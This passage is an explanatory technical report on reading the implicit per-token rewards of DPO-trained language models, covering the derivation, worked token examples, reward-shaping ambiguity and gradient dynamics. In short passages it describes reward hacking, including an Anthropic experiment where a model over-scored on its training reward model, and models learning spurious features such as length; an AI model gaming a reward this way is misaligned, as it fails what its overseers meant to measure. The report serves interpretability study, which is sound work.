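# Reading the implicit per-token rewards of preference-trained language models

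## Preference training and the reward contained in a probability ratio

The implicit token reward is a number that compares the probabilities two versions of a language model give to the next word in a text. One version has gone through preference training, which means training on judgements that one answer is better than another. The other, called the reference model, is usually the same model before that training. The number is positive when the trained version gives the word a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives a lower one. It can be called a reward because, as algebra published in 2023 shows, the numbers for a whole answer add up to the score that training fitted to the judgements. Anyone who has both versions can compute it for every word of any text. This makes it an easily computed candidate for the difficult task of finding out what a model learned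 from its preference data, including things its makers never meant to teach.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response tokens so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. After the prefix "The capital of France is", a decent model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris".

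The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\pi$ for the model. Then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and everything in this subject that concerns single tokens rests on that.

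Models acquire their probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a randomly initialized network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Every token counts equally, whatever the quality of its source, so the pretrained model cannot distinguish preferred answers from dispreferred ones. Supervised fine-tuning then continues next-token training on a curated set of prompts with good responses. The fine-tuned model usually serves as both the starting point for preference training and the reference model.

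### From a pair of answers to a difference in reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. This format became standard partly because people find it easier to rank two answers than to give either one an absolute score. For example, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the one a human preferred.

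A strong language model, rather than a human, now chooses the preferred response in most of the popular datasets, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

To learn from such pairs, one needs a link between "how good" and "how often preferred". The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the two scores as follows:

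$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change them. The model simplifies preferences by putting all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which do occur when annotators disagree.

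### Two routes to a preference-trained model

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first build an explicit reward model. They take the fine-tuned language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and train it until chosen responses outscore rejected ones in the way Bradley-Terry predicts. They then let the language model write responses and adjust it to earn a high score, typically with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. The quantity to maximise is

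$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the model in training writes things that the reference would hardly ever write. Beta sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model can start writing texts on which the reward model was never accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. This setup takes a lot of memory, since Wang and colleagues count four models that must be loaded at once.

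In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to optimize this objective without an explicit reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, follows from three steps of algebra.

Suppose for a moment that somebody knows the reward $r$. Which model maximises the objective? Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a constant for each prompt, and use it to build the distribution

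$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by the exponential of reward over beta and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $\pi^*$ this way is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

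The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The uncomputable constant is still there, but Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of language model probabilities. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the settings that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss, with $y^+$ for the chosen and $y^-$ for the rejected response:

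$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference. Their difference is the margin. Lambert remarks that DPO is at its core a method for fitting a reward model, and that people often mistake it for one that trains a language model directly without a reward model.

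Rafailov and colleagues proved that the restriction to log-ratios loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model, and each family of such functions contains exactly one with the log-ratio form. Because this form drops the prompt-dependent amount, implicit rewards can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. An implicit reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean the first response is better.

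### One number for each token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, under either model, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each term on the right is the token reward of one token. Take a response of three tokens, with natural logarithms and a beta of 0.1:

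| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | +0.110 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.069 |
| Whole response | 0.090 | 0.135 | 1.5 | +0.041 |

As a check, the bottom row shows that multiplying the probabilities first and then taking the log-ratio gives the same 0.041 as adding the token rewards.

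The scores measure how much training changed each token's probability, not how high that probability is. The first token has a probability of 0.5 under both models, so it scores zero. The third scores below zero even though the trained model still gives it a probability of 0.45. The maximum score depends on the reference model's probability. Because no probability can exceed 1, a token that started at 0.90 could score at most about 0.011, but its score has no lower limit.

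These rewards are also small. Against a rejected response with an implicit reward of zero, a margin of 0.041 gives a predicted 51% chance that people will prefer this response. A 73% chance requires a margin of 1, which at a beta of 0.1 means a probability ratio of about 22,000. A 200-token response reaches that ratio if the probability of each token rises by about 5%. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarisation, so the sizes of token rewards from different training runs can't be compared without accounting for beta.

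Computing the token rewards takes one pass of the text through each model and a subtraction. The code released with DPO returns the implicit rewards of whole responses as a by-product, and doing the same subtraction before summing over tokens gives the token rewards. Neither model needs to have written the text.

### Other training methods, with and without a reference model

The calculation also works for methods related to DPO whose loss contains the same ratio. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target for the gap, because under Bradley-Terry a pair that everybody judges the same way implies an infinite gap. KTO learns from single responses marked thumbs up or down, and R-DPO adds a correction for length. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that any loss will work as long as training expresses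 the reward as a log-ratio, and their result holds down to single tokens. They trained such models on solutions to mathematics problems with four different losses, one of which simply classified answers as right or wrong.

The calculation can also be done for a model trained by the two-stage route, since the objective is the same. However, the log-ratio then equals the explicit reward, up to the prompt constant, only if the reinforcement learning reached the optimum, which is not guaranteed.

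For another group of methods the reference model is missing from the loss. The best known is SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which defines the reward of a response as its average log-probability under the trained model alone:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This too is a sum over tokens, but the terms are never positive, and they come close to zero wherever the next token is easy to guess. Colouring a text by them would mostly show how predictable it is, and would mix what preference training changed with what the model knew before. One can of course still divide by the probabilities of the starting model. The result is then a measure of change, and no longer the quantity that training fitted to the preferences. ORPO, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which Meng and colleagues list beside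 SimPO, lack the reference in the same way.

Part of their case for dropping the reference is that, after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. A response can therefore have the higher implicit reward even when the model is less likely to write it than the other response.

### What a coloured response might show

Each token has its own reward, so we can print a response with every token shaded by its reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) did this in *From r to Q* with two summaries of a post about a job offer. One summary was accurate. In the other, they had raised the salary from 38k to 250k and changed an entry-level position to a management position, and the shading highlighted the altered words. Pictures like this suggest that the shading marks what the model learned was preferred and dispreferred, and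 the rest of this report examines whether it does.

Much of the interest in reading these rewards is in catching two kinds of failure. One is learning a spurious feature, a property that goes with preferred responses in the data without making them better. A trainee teacher who learns to mark from graded essays, for example, might start giving points for typing because the best essays happened to be typed. Preference data contains many such features. Rafailov and colleagues found in their DPO study that GPT-4, when asked simply which of two summaries was better, favoured longer and more repetitive ones than humans did. Labels from such a judge would associate length with the chosen responses. With the Olmo 3 recipe, any verbal habit of the larger Qwen model also becomes associated with the chosen responses, whether or not it is helpful.

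Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward used in training while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they close, some will hang up on difficult callers. Wang and colleagues describe a language model example from Anthropic, where researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. The two reward models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high rewards, where the one used in training scored the language model too highly.

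If token rewards showed what a model had learned to favour, they would reveal spurious features and might also reveal the habits behind a hacked reward. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the loss contains only the sum of the token rewards in each response. For the three-token response above, any three token rewards that add up to 0.041 would have given the same loss. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, therefore call the credit on individual tokens only weakly identified, and they warn that it may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

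## What the number on a single token means

The token rewards of a response add up to its implicit reward. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that for an ideally trained model, each token's number is the change that token makes to the response's prospects of a high reward, not the reward the token itself earned. A harmless word can therefore get a bad score because of what usually follows it, and the word that contains the mistake can score zero.

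### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treated a response as one choice out of all possible responses, while the token-level derivation treats it as a sequence of choices, one per token. At each step, the state $s_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$, and the action is $y_t$ itself. The next state $s_{t+1}$ is always the old prefix with $y_t$ appended. Each token can have a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and these rewards add up to the reward of the response. In ordinary preference training, the whole reward is assigned to the last token because people judge finished answers, but the derivation holds however the reward is divided among the tokens.

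The objective of preference training splits up in the same way, since the log-ratio inside the KL penalty is itself a sum over tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \left( r(s_t, y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

The soft value $V(s)$ of a prefix $s$ is the most that a model can add to this sum, on average, by writing the rest of the response. A finished response has a value of zero.

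The values follow by working backwards from the end. Just before the last token, the model faces the same problem as in the original derivation, with single tokens in the place of whole responses, and the solution has the same form. At an earlier prefix, a token $a$ earns its own reward and also leads to a new prefix, $sa$, that is worth $V(sa)$. So $r(s,a) + V(sa)$ takes the place of the reward, and

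$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V(sa))/\beta}.$$

This is a Bellman equation, the usual name for a formula that expresses the value of a situation through the values one step later. The model that achieves this value has the probabilities

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

Dividing by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by beta gives the result:

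$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The token reward equals the token's immediate reward, plus the value of the prefix after the token is added, minus the value of the prefix before it.

Substituting the Bellman equation into itself until the response ends shows that $V(s)$ is beta times the logarithm of the average of $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward still to come and the average is over continuations sampled from the reference model. When beta is very large, $V(s)$ approaches the plain average of $R$. When beta is very small, it approaches the highest $R$ of any continuation the reference model could write. In between, high-reward continuations count for more than low-reward ones, but only if the reference model has a reasonable chance of writing them.

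Adding up the token rewards of a response cancels the intermediate values, because one token adds $V(s_{t+1})$ and the next subtracts it. The sum is the total reward minus $V(x)$, the value of the bare prompt. $V(x)$ is the same constant as the earlier $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it again drops out of the margin, and the token-level derivation gives the same DPO loss.

### An advantage, and how it differs from a Q-value

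Reinforcement learning researchers call such a quantity an advantage. The advantage of a choice is how much it improves on the outcome expected before it. One can score chess moves this way by comparing the evaluation of the position before and after each move. If checkmate was already forced, the move that delivers it scores zero, and the credit goes to the earlier move that forced it.

Two recent papers on training models to reason define the ideal credit for a token in these terms. *OPPO* (2026) uses the value after the token minus the value before it, where the value is the chance that the final answer will be correct. These differences add up to the total credit available, which is the final result minus the starting value. *TPPO* (2026) describes the same quantity as the change the token causes in the probability of eventual success. The PPO algorithm trains a separate network to estimate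 such values. That network is unnecessary if the log-ratio already contains them, and a survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), suggests that credit assignment may be a by-product of preference training.

The same survey wrongly says that the log-ratio corresponds to a soft Q-value. The mistake is easy to make because the full title of Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls a language model "secretly a Q-function". A Q-value is the total reward expected after choosing a token, including what was already expected before the choice. In their derivation, the Q-values are the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. The log-ratio is the Q-value minus $V(s)$ and the reference model's contribution.

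Colouring a response by Q-value would highlight every token when the response is going well, because all the Q-values are high. Colouring by advantage highlights only the tokens where the prospects change. Adding the same amount to all the logits at a prefix changes the Q-values but not the probabilities, so the probabilities alone don't determine the Q-values. Log-ratios avoid this problem because they are computed from probabilities.

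### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, beta is 1, and the reference model gives each of two options at each step a probability of 0.5. The first token is A or B. The reward is given only at the second token, and it is $\ln 4$ (about 1.386) if the first token was A and 0 if it was B, regardless of which second token the model writes.

After A the reward is certain, so that prefix has a value of 1.386. After B the value is 0. At the start the value is $\ln(0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1) = \ln 2.5$, or 0.916. No reward arrives at token A, but it raises the value from 0.916 to 1.386, so its token reward is +0.470. Token B lowers the value to 0, so its token reward is −0.916. The reward of 1.386 arrives at the second token after A, but the value was already 1.386, so that token's reward is 0. A second token after B also gets 0, so the credit goes to the first token in both cases,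 one token before the reward arrives.

Calculating from the probabilities gives the same values. The optimal model writes A with probability 0.8, and $\ln(0.8/0.5)$ is 0.470. It writes B with probability 0.2, and $\ln(0.2/0.5)$ is −0.916. At the second step, its probabilities are the same as the reference's.

Something similar should happen in real text. Suppose raters dislike needless refusals, and most refusals open with "Sorry". After that word, both versions of the model may continue in much the same way. The penalty then falls on "Sorry", even though raters disliked the refusal rather than the apology, and the clause that refuses stays near zero. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model has learned to avoid apologies.

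Now change one thing. Let one of the two continuations of B also earn $\ln 4$:

| Token | Value before | Reward earned | Value after | Token reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.179 | 0 | 1.386 | +0.208 | 0.615 |
| B | 1.179 | 0 | 0.916 | −0.262 | 0.385 |
| Either token after A | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good token after B | 0.916 | 1.386 | 0 | +0.470 | 0.8 |
| Bad token after B | 0.916 | 0 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.2 |

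B followed by the good token is as good a response as any, and its token rewards add up to 0.208, the same total as for a response that starts with A. B's own reward is still negative, because writing B introduced the risk of a bad response. An excellent answer can therefore contain tokens with negative rewards.

The score of A has also fallen by more than half, although nothing that follows A has changed. A token's score depends on alternatives that do not appear in the text, and here the start of the response became more promising, so there was less for A to improve.

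An advantage also depends on which model writes the rest of the response, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the chance of success from a given prefix is relative to that model. A correct but difficult step in a proof can have a low chance of success because the model would probably get the next steps wrong, and this lowers the step's advantage.

### The log-ratio as information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived the log-ratio without starting from a reward. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about which text will appear, and the trained model as the updated belief after learning some fact $X$ about the text, for example that it is safe. Whether $X$ holds must depend only on the text, not on which model wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities of a response is then proportional to the probability of $X$ given that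 response. They define this for whole responses, but a token-level version follows from ordinary probability theory. A token's log-ratio is how much adding that token changes the log-probability that the finished text will have property $X$, if the reference model writes the rest. This is again an advantage, with "the text turns out safe" in place of a reward. Won and colleagues also proved that the log-ratio is, up to a constant, the only reward that lets preference training recover the target model, provided that the preferences encode the difference between the target and the reference. To test that condition, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two instruction datasets, using either the log-ratio or the trained model's log-probability alone as the reward. The log-ratio led to higher scores from a separate reward model, which supports their account of the data but doesn't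 identify $X$. They proved that a suitable $X$ exists for any two models that give every text some probability, but it may not be a property people have a word for.

### Rewards that no comparison can separate

In the first version of the example, the reward came at the second token, but the log-ratio assigned it to the first. Comparisons between whole responses cannot show which placement is right.

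The reason comes from older work on reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards along the way to guide it. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides describe an agent on a simulated bicycle that drove in circles because its rewards were badly shaped. The slides present *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give a safe way to shape rewards. Their method assigns every situation a number $\Phi$, called its potential. When later rewards are not discounted, the extra reward for each step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. A ride in a circle ends where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero. They proved that adding rewards in this way never changes which behaviour is optimal, and that any other addition might, unless one knows more about the environment.

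Applied to text, the shaped reward is

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

with a potential of zero for finished responses. Over a whole response the potentials cancel except for the one at the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a pair. Every margin stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. The formula for the token reward has exactly this shape, with $V$ as the potential. Four rewards for the first version of the example make the point:

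| Reward | A | Token after A | B | Token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid at once | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 0.470 | 0 | −0.916 | 0 |
| An odd one | 10 | −8.614 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the total reward for a response that starts with A is 1.386 higher than for one that starts with B, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the A response 80% of the time. The row with the 10 fits the preferences as well as the others do, even though it looks absurd.

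Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinitely many comparisons of complete sequences leave this shaping ambiguity in the reward. Preference datasets for language models contain complete answers, so the ambiguity applies to them. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments would remove it, because they include comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment. Both results assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly.

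The same limit applies when rewards are inferred from a model's behaviour instead of from comparisons. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, an objective closely related to the KL-penalised one. They proved that for any value function, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone can't determine the reward because, with a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, a reward function has $k$ free numbers at each prefix, while the probabilities have only $k-1$, since they must sum to one. The missing number is the value of the prefix. The problem remains for sequences of limited length, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions.

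Cao and colleagues showed that observing two agents with the same reward can resolve the ambiguity, provided the agents act under sufficiently different rules or discount future rewards at different rates. This is hard to apply to text generation, because appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, and preference training normally uses no discounting.

The log-ratio is one representative of a large family of rewards. It is the member whose soft value is zero at every prefix, because each token's number already includes the token's effect on the future. This choice is convenient, but others are possible. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, selects a representative by least squares. "The model assigns this word a reward of 0.47" is therefore true only by convention. The probabilities are less arbitrary,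 since, as Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, the likelihood ratios of a target model identify that model uniquely.

### The zero point, the ceiling and the missing floor

It is tempting to read zero as neutral, positive numbers as approval and negative numbers as disapproval. This works for a single token in the narrow sense that the sign shows whether its probability rose or fell. It works less well for a text. At any prefix, the average token reward over the tokens the reference would write is

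$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

as Rafailov and colleagues show, and a KL divergence is never negative. Text written by the reference model will therefore have slightly negative token rewards on average wherever training changed anything, which is also part of their explanation for why the likelihood of chosen responses falls during training.

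For the first token of the original example, the average under the reference is $0.5 \times 0.470 - 0.5 \times 0.916$, or −0.223. Under the optimal model it is $0.8 \times 0.470 - 0.2 \times 0.916$, or +0.193. In general, averaging over the trained model's own choices gives plus beta times the KL divergence taken in the other direction. The per-token rewards are therefore negative on average for text the reference wrote and positive on average for text the trained model wrote. A slightly negative total doesn't mean that training taught the model to avoid a text. It is more informative to compare the total with those of other texts by the same writer on similar prompts than with zero.

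OPPO and TPPO instead compute advantages from plain averages over the continuations of the model being trained, so the advantages of the model's possible next tokens average exactly zero.

The scale is lopsided as well, because token rewards have a ceiling, $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but no floor. With a beta of 0.1:

| Reference probability | Trained probability | Token reward | Ceiling |
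|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | +0.230 | 0.691 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.230 | 0.011 |

In the top row, training cut the combined probability of all other tokens by nine tenths, but the score is very small. In the middle row, training made a very rare word somewhat less rare, and the score is 24 times as large. A list of the highest-scoring tokens in a corpus will therefore lean towards words that were unlikely under the reference model, while the lowest-scoring tokens can have had any probability under it.

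This ceiling makes sense given the derivation. If the reference model would almost certainly write a token anyway, the prefix's value already includes nearly all of the token's benefit, so writing it adds little. A low positive score on a predictable word may just mean that the word was expected, and isn't evidence that the word was unimportant to the people who judged the answer.

### From the ideal model to a trained one

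This describes $\pi^*$, the model that maximises the objective exactly. A real model is trained for a finite number of steps on a finite set of pairs, but the formula still produces a number for every token. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any language model is optimal for some reward function over tokens. This makes DPO very flexible, but it also means that the log ratios between any two models with the same vocabulary can be called advantages. If someone trains a model a little longer on cookery books, its log ratio to the earlier version will be positive on many cooking terms. Some reward function makes those numbers exactly right, though nobody expressed a preference about anything. Showing that a preference caused a ratio therefore requires a control, such as a second model trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random.

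Even when preferences did cause the change, they may not have determined which tokens it affected. In principle, if a model fitted the preferences between all possible responses to a prompt, those preferences would determine the probability of every response, and therefore of each token given its prefix. Real data have only two responses per prompt, which is far too few to do this.

The two-token example shows how much this leaves open. Call the possible second tokens C and D, and suppose that the training data contain one kind of pair, in which people prefer AC to BD 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the margin is 1.386. Here are two models that achieve it:

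| Model | A | C after A | B | D after B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the first step | +0.470 | 0 | −0.916 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Changes only the second step | 0 | +0.470 | 0 | −0.916 | 1.386 |

Both models have the same loss. Shading the responses by token reward would suggest that people care how an answer opens under one model, and how it ends under the other. The models also score AD and BC differently, but nobody compared those responses. Nothing in the data favours either model, so the network's architecture and how it is trained determine which one we get.

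The log-ratio can also differ from the advantage because a network with a fixed set of parameters cannot represent every possible distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2026) showed that, for such models, DPO is not generally equivalent to fitting a reward and then optimising it. DPO can reverse the order of preferences or produce a worse model than the one it started from, and its result can depend on how the preference data are distributed. In these cases, the log-ratio does not even approximate the advantage for the reward behind the labels.

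Reasoning problems offer one way to test how much of this happens in practice. If the ideal held, the sum of the token rewards up to some point in a solution would equal the value of that prefix minus the value of the prompt, so it should drop when the solution goes wrong. Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio but changed the training, fitting this running sum, divided by the length of the prefix, to the final outcome at every prefix and not just at the end. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, this raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in step-by-step solutions, to 39.1, compared with 27.8 after DPO and 25.4 after training on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions. The score for choosing the best of several complete solutions improved far less, to 28.1 from 25.1 and 26.3. This is one very small model, and the test solutions had a different format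 from those in training, which may have hurt the older methods. But the results are what one would expect if training on whole responses gets the totals roughly right and leaves the division among tokens poorly constrained.

The division isn't stable during training either. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared rankings of tokens by reward size at intermediate points of a run with the ranking at the end. The rankings grew more alike over time, but the overlap between their top 20% of tokens remained limited. Which tokens stand out most in a shaded response therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

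## How training spreads a preference over the tokens

The training process determines how reward is divided among tokens, because the preference data don't. DPO uses gradient descent, which at each step calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. As a result, the size of a token's reward depends heavily on how uncertain the model was at that position, and the reward can be negative even for a token that people preferred.

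### One weight for the whole pair

Let $m$ be the margin of a training pair. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, write out the gradient of the DPO loss token by token:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right].$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of every token in the chosen response up and every token in the rejected response down. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same for all of them. It equals half of beta at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and falls to about a tenth of that at a margin of 3. All of a pair's tokens therefore lose influence together as the model learns to separate the two responses. The reference model affects the gradient only through the margin, so it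 changes the size of a pair's update but not which tokens are updated.

Suppose a rejected answer has 200 tokens and its only fault is a wrong date. Nothing in the formula identifies the date as the problem, so the gradient pushes down on every token, including the correct ones, with the same weight.

If both responses open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel, because each word follows the same prefix in both responses. Any token reward on a shared opening must therefore come from other pairs or from side effects of the pushes on later tokens. After the responses first differ, a token that appears in both, such as a comma, follows a different prefix in each, so its pushes need not cancel.

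The share of the training update that goes to irrelevant tokens depends on how the chosen and rejected outputs differ. Fodeh and colleagues studied models that extract information from text as structured records, where the two outputs may differ in a single label. The tokens that determined correctness made up only 20.0% of the output in one dataset and 13.4% in another. The rest was mostly brackets, field names and other formatting. The researchers found that ordinary DPO could direct a substantial part of its gradient to these other tokens, an effect they call gradient dilution.

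*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for pairs with minimal edits. It proves that the gradient concentrates on the changed tokens if $n\epsilon < \sqrt{k}\,\delta$, where $k$ is the number of changed positions, $n$ is the number of shared ones, $\delta$ is the smallest push at a changed position, and $\epsilon$ is the largest push left over at a shared one. With four changed tokens and 200 shared ones, the leftover push at each shared position must stay below 1% of the smallest push at a changed one. That is plausible if the edit hardly affects what follows, as when one figure replaces another in a table, but much less so for pairs of freely written answers, which make up most preference data.

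### How a preference can still become localised

If every token in a pair gets the same weight, the wrong date can stand out only because of what happens across many pairs. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs "the" occurs 5,000 times in chosen responses and 5,000 times in rejected ones, while "Certainly" occurs 300 times in chosen responses and 100 times in rejected ones. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so if the network treated every occurrence of a word alike, the pushes on "the" would cancel and "Certainly" would receive a net upward push from 200 occurrences. Training can single out errors in the same way, since correct phrases appear on both sides and errors appear mostly in rejected responses. It can also single out any other difference between the two sides, such as a verbal habit that happens to be more common in chosen responses, whether or not that difference is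 the reason for the preference.

Networks don't treat all occurrences alike, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how far the effect of one example reaches. To a first approximation, the change that one training step makes to the model's log-probabilities on another example is a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\,\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u).$$

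Here $x_u$ is the training example, $x_o$ is the example we observe, and $\eta$ is the step size. $G$ is the push that the loss applies to the model's logits on the training example. $K$ measures how similar the two examples are under the network's parameters, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" for images of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. In a language model, a push on one answer likewise spreads to answers that the model represents similarly. The analysis assumes that these similarities stay fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland checked in experiments on digits and language models.

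A token reward therefore combines direct pushes on that token with indirect effects from thousands of other positions.

### Why uncertain positions move more

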